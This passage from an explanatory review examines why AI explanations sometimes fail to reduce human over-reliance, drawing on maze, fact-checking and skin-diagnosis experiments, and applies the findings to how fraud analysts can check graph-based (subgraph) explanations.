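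Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Agreement with the AI rose significantly with neutral reasons (p = 0.03). The evidence for a rise was slightly weaker with persuasive reasons, and the effect tapered off with extreme ones, which participants may have found hard to believe. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. With 80 participants per style, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference about five times the size of Haag's pooled effect, so it does not rule out a small gain or loss in accuracy. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which may have made them warier of bad advice.

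### The cost of checking

A second account of over-reliance is that people choose whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. If checking doesn't seem worth the effort, they accept the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced it when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

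Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can trace a marked route and check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A list of payments cannot prove fraud in that way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. If so, even a perfectly faithful account of a model's reasoning may not help. Fok and Weld developed this theory to explain other researchers' mixed results, so it still needs testing in experiments that vary only how easily people can verify an answer.

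A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives it some support. The paper cites Bansal's and Vasconcelos's papers among conflicting findings on over-reliance. Participants judged a language model's answers using explanations and evidence they could read for themselves. The explanations were highlighted words, a short written reason or the model's step-by-step reasoning, and they did not increase over-reliance compared with having none. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied more on the AI made more use of the explanations, and those who relied less made more use of the evidence. This is only a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look for evidence.

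The effort account can also explain the skin-image results. A person without medical training can't easily check whether an irregular border means cancer, so it is easier to accept the answer. The two accounts predict different results when checking is easy. If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, they should still follow wrong advice more often when given one, but if the effort of checking is the obstacle, they should catch the error.

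Checking also takes time from other cases. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive reasons. The measured times understate the delay, because timing started only after the text had finished appearing word by word. For fraud work, suppose each explanation takes ten seconds to read, about as much time as SHAP added for the merchant's analysts, and one in 50 corrects a decision. Each correction then takes 500 seconds of reading, a little less than the ten minutes that the merchant's second trial allowed for one escalation. At one correction in 500 alerts, it would take almost an hour and a half.

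### Explanations that repeat what people know

A third account is that explanations add little because experts already know or can see what the explanations contain. In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, a much harder task than telling a melanoma from a mole. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written reason raised it by 17.7.

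A doctor who reads "Lyme disease" can recall the typical rash without a paragraph describing it, so the name alone may have been enough. But the gap between 25.8 and 17.7 points was not significant (p = 0.27), and redundancy would better explain why the written reasons didn't help than why they might have done harm. The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). Among the lay participants, written reasons made this match worse when the AI was wrong.

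Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. An expert tests the explanation against existing knowledge, while a novice uses it to form an opinion. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that people who get one diagnosis in nine right have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is better evidence that experience protects people, because both groups did the same task.

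Their measure of deference needs similar care. It counts participants as deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong, and they report that deferential lay people had been less accurate without help than other lay people (65.8 against 72.5 per cent). Some of this difference follows from the definition, because less accurate participants are more likely to miss all of those images even if they ignore the AI. With two such images, a person who ignored the AI and was right half the time would miss both in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for someone who was right 70 per cent of the time.

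This measure also depended on whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among physicians with written reasons, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, though final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders. A fraud analyst always sees the AI's output first, which is the riskier order, because the flag opens the case. A bank could still ask for the analyst's opinion before showing the explanation.

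### What an analyst can check in a subgraph

None of these experiments showed participants a subgraph. The conclusions below are inferences from studies of written reasons, heat maps, examples and feature lists, and they could be wrong for graphs.

A subgraph explanation makes several kinds of claim at once, and they differ greatly in how easily an analyst can check them.

| Claim | How to check it | Effort |
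|---|---|---|
| A paid T £900 on 3 March | Open the payment record | Seconds |
| T shares an address with another customer | Compare two customer records | Seconds |
| Other customers have reported A | Search past complaints | Minutes |
| The payment was wages | Find a payroll record or call the customer | Minutes to days |
| The model relied on A's payment | Rerun the model without it | Impossible from the records alone |
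| No other evidence supports the flag | Rerun the model on many combinations | Impossible from the records alone |

An analyst learns the least about the model from the easiest checks. All three of T's payments exist, so an explanation that named only C would pass the first check as easily as one that named A and B. Five payments picked at random would pass too. An analyst who has confirmed the amounts, dates and addresses has verified only the bank's records, but may believe that the explanation is correct. The lay participants who saw that a mole was lopsided were in much the same position.

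If the competence account applies to graphs, they could mislead most here, because a diagram with named accounts, sums of money and arrows between them resembles a human investigator's case file. Analysts who saw one would then uphold more flags, including false ones, and the effect would be similar if the highlighted payments were chosen at random. The results from the merchant's analysts cast some doubt on the simplest version of this account, since sensible explanations raised their confidence and nonsensical ones did not. However, a random subgraph is harder to recognise as nonsense than an explanation that cites the last two digits of an IP address, because every payment in the subgraph is real and involves the customer under review.

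Explanations look more promising as a way to save analysts time, at least when confirming fraud. Suppose an account has 40 payments and each takes 30 seconds to look up. Checking them all takes 20 minutes, while checking only the five that an explanation highlights takes two and a half minutes. If one of those five senders is a known fraudster, the analyst has evidence of fraud whether or not the model used it. An unfaithful explanation could therefore also save time if it pointed to suspicious accounts often enough.

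Clearing a customer is harder. Even if all five senders prove innocent, the flag may be due to others, as in the version of T's graph with extra senders D and E. The customer may also have committed a fraud that the model can't detect. To be safe, the analyst would have to check some of the remaining 35 payments, which reduces the work saved. An analyst under time pressure might instead stop after five and either clear the account too early or leave the flag in place because nothing has disproved it. These two failures call for different remedies, so a trial should count them separately rather than report only total errors.

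Software can do some of the checking that the analyst cannot. For example, it can rerun the model without A's payment and report that the fraud probability falls from 82 to 38 per cent, which shows that the model relied on the payment. The analyst has to trust the rerun, but the bank can test the code once for all alerts, whereas it would have to check each newly written rationale separately. The result describes the model and does not show whether A's money was stolen, so a display should keep it separate from evidence about the customer's guilt.

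The further a subgraph reaches, the less it repeats what the analyst can already see. A and B already appear in T's list of payments, so naming them only tells the analyst where to look first. A model with two layers could also have used the fact that A received money the day before from an account the bank has since closed for fraud. The analyst might never have opened A's history, and a graph explanation has the best chance of doing better than a list of features in cases like this. However, links further from the customer tend to be harder to check. If the money reached A from another bank, the analyst may have no record of who sent it or why.
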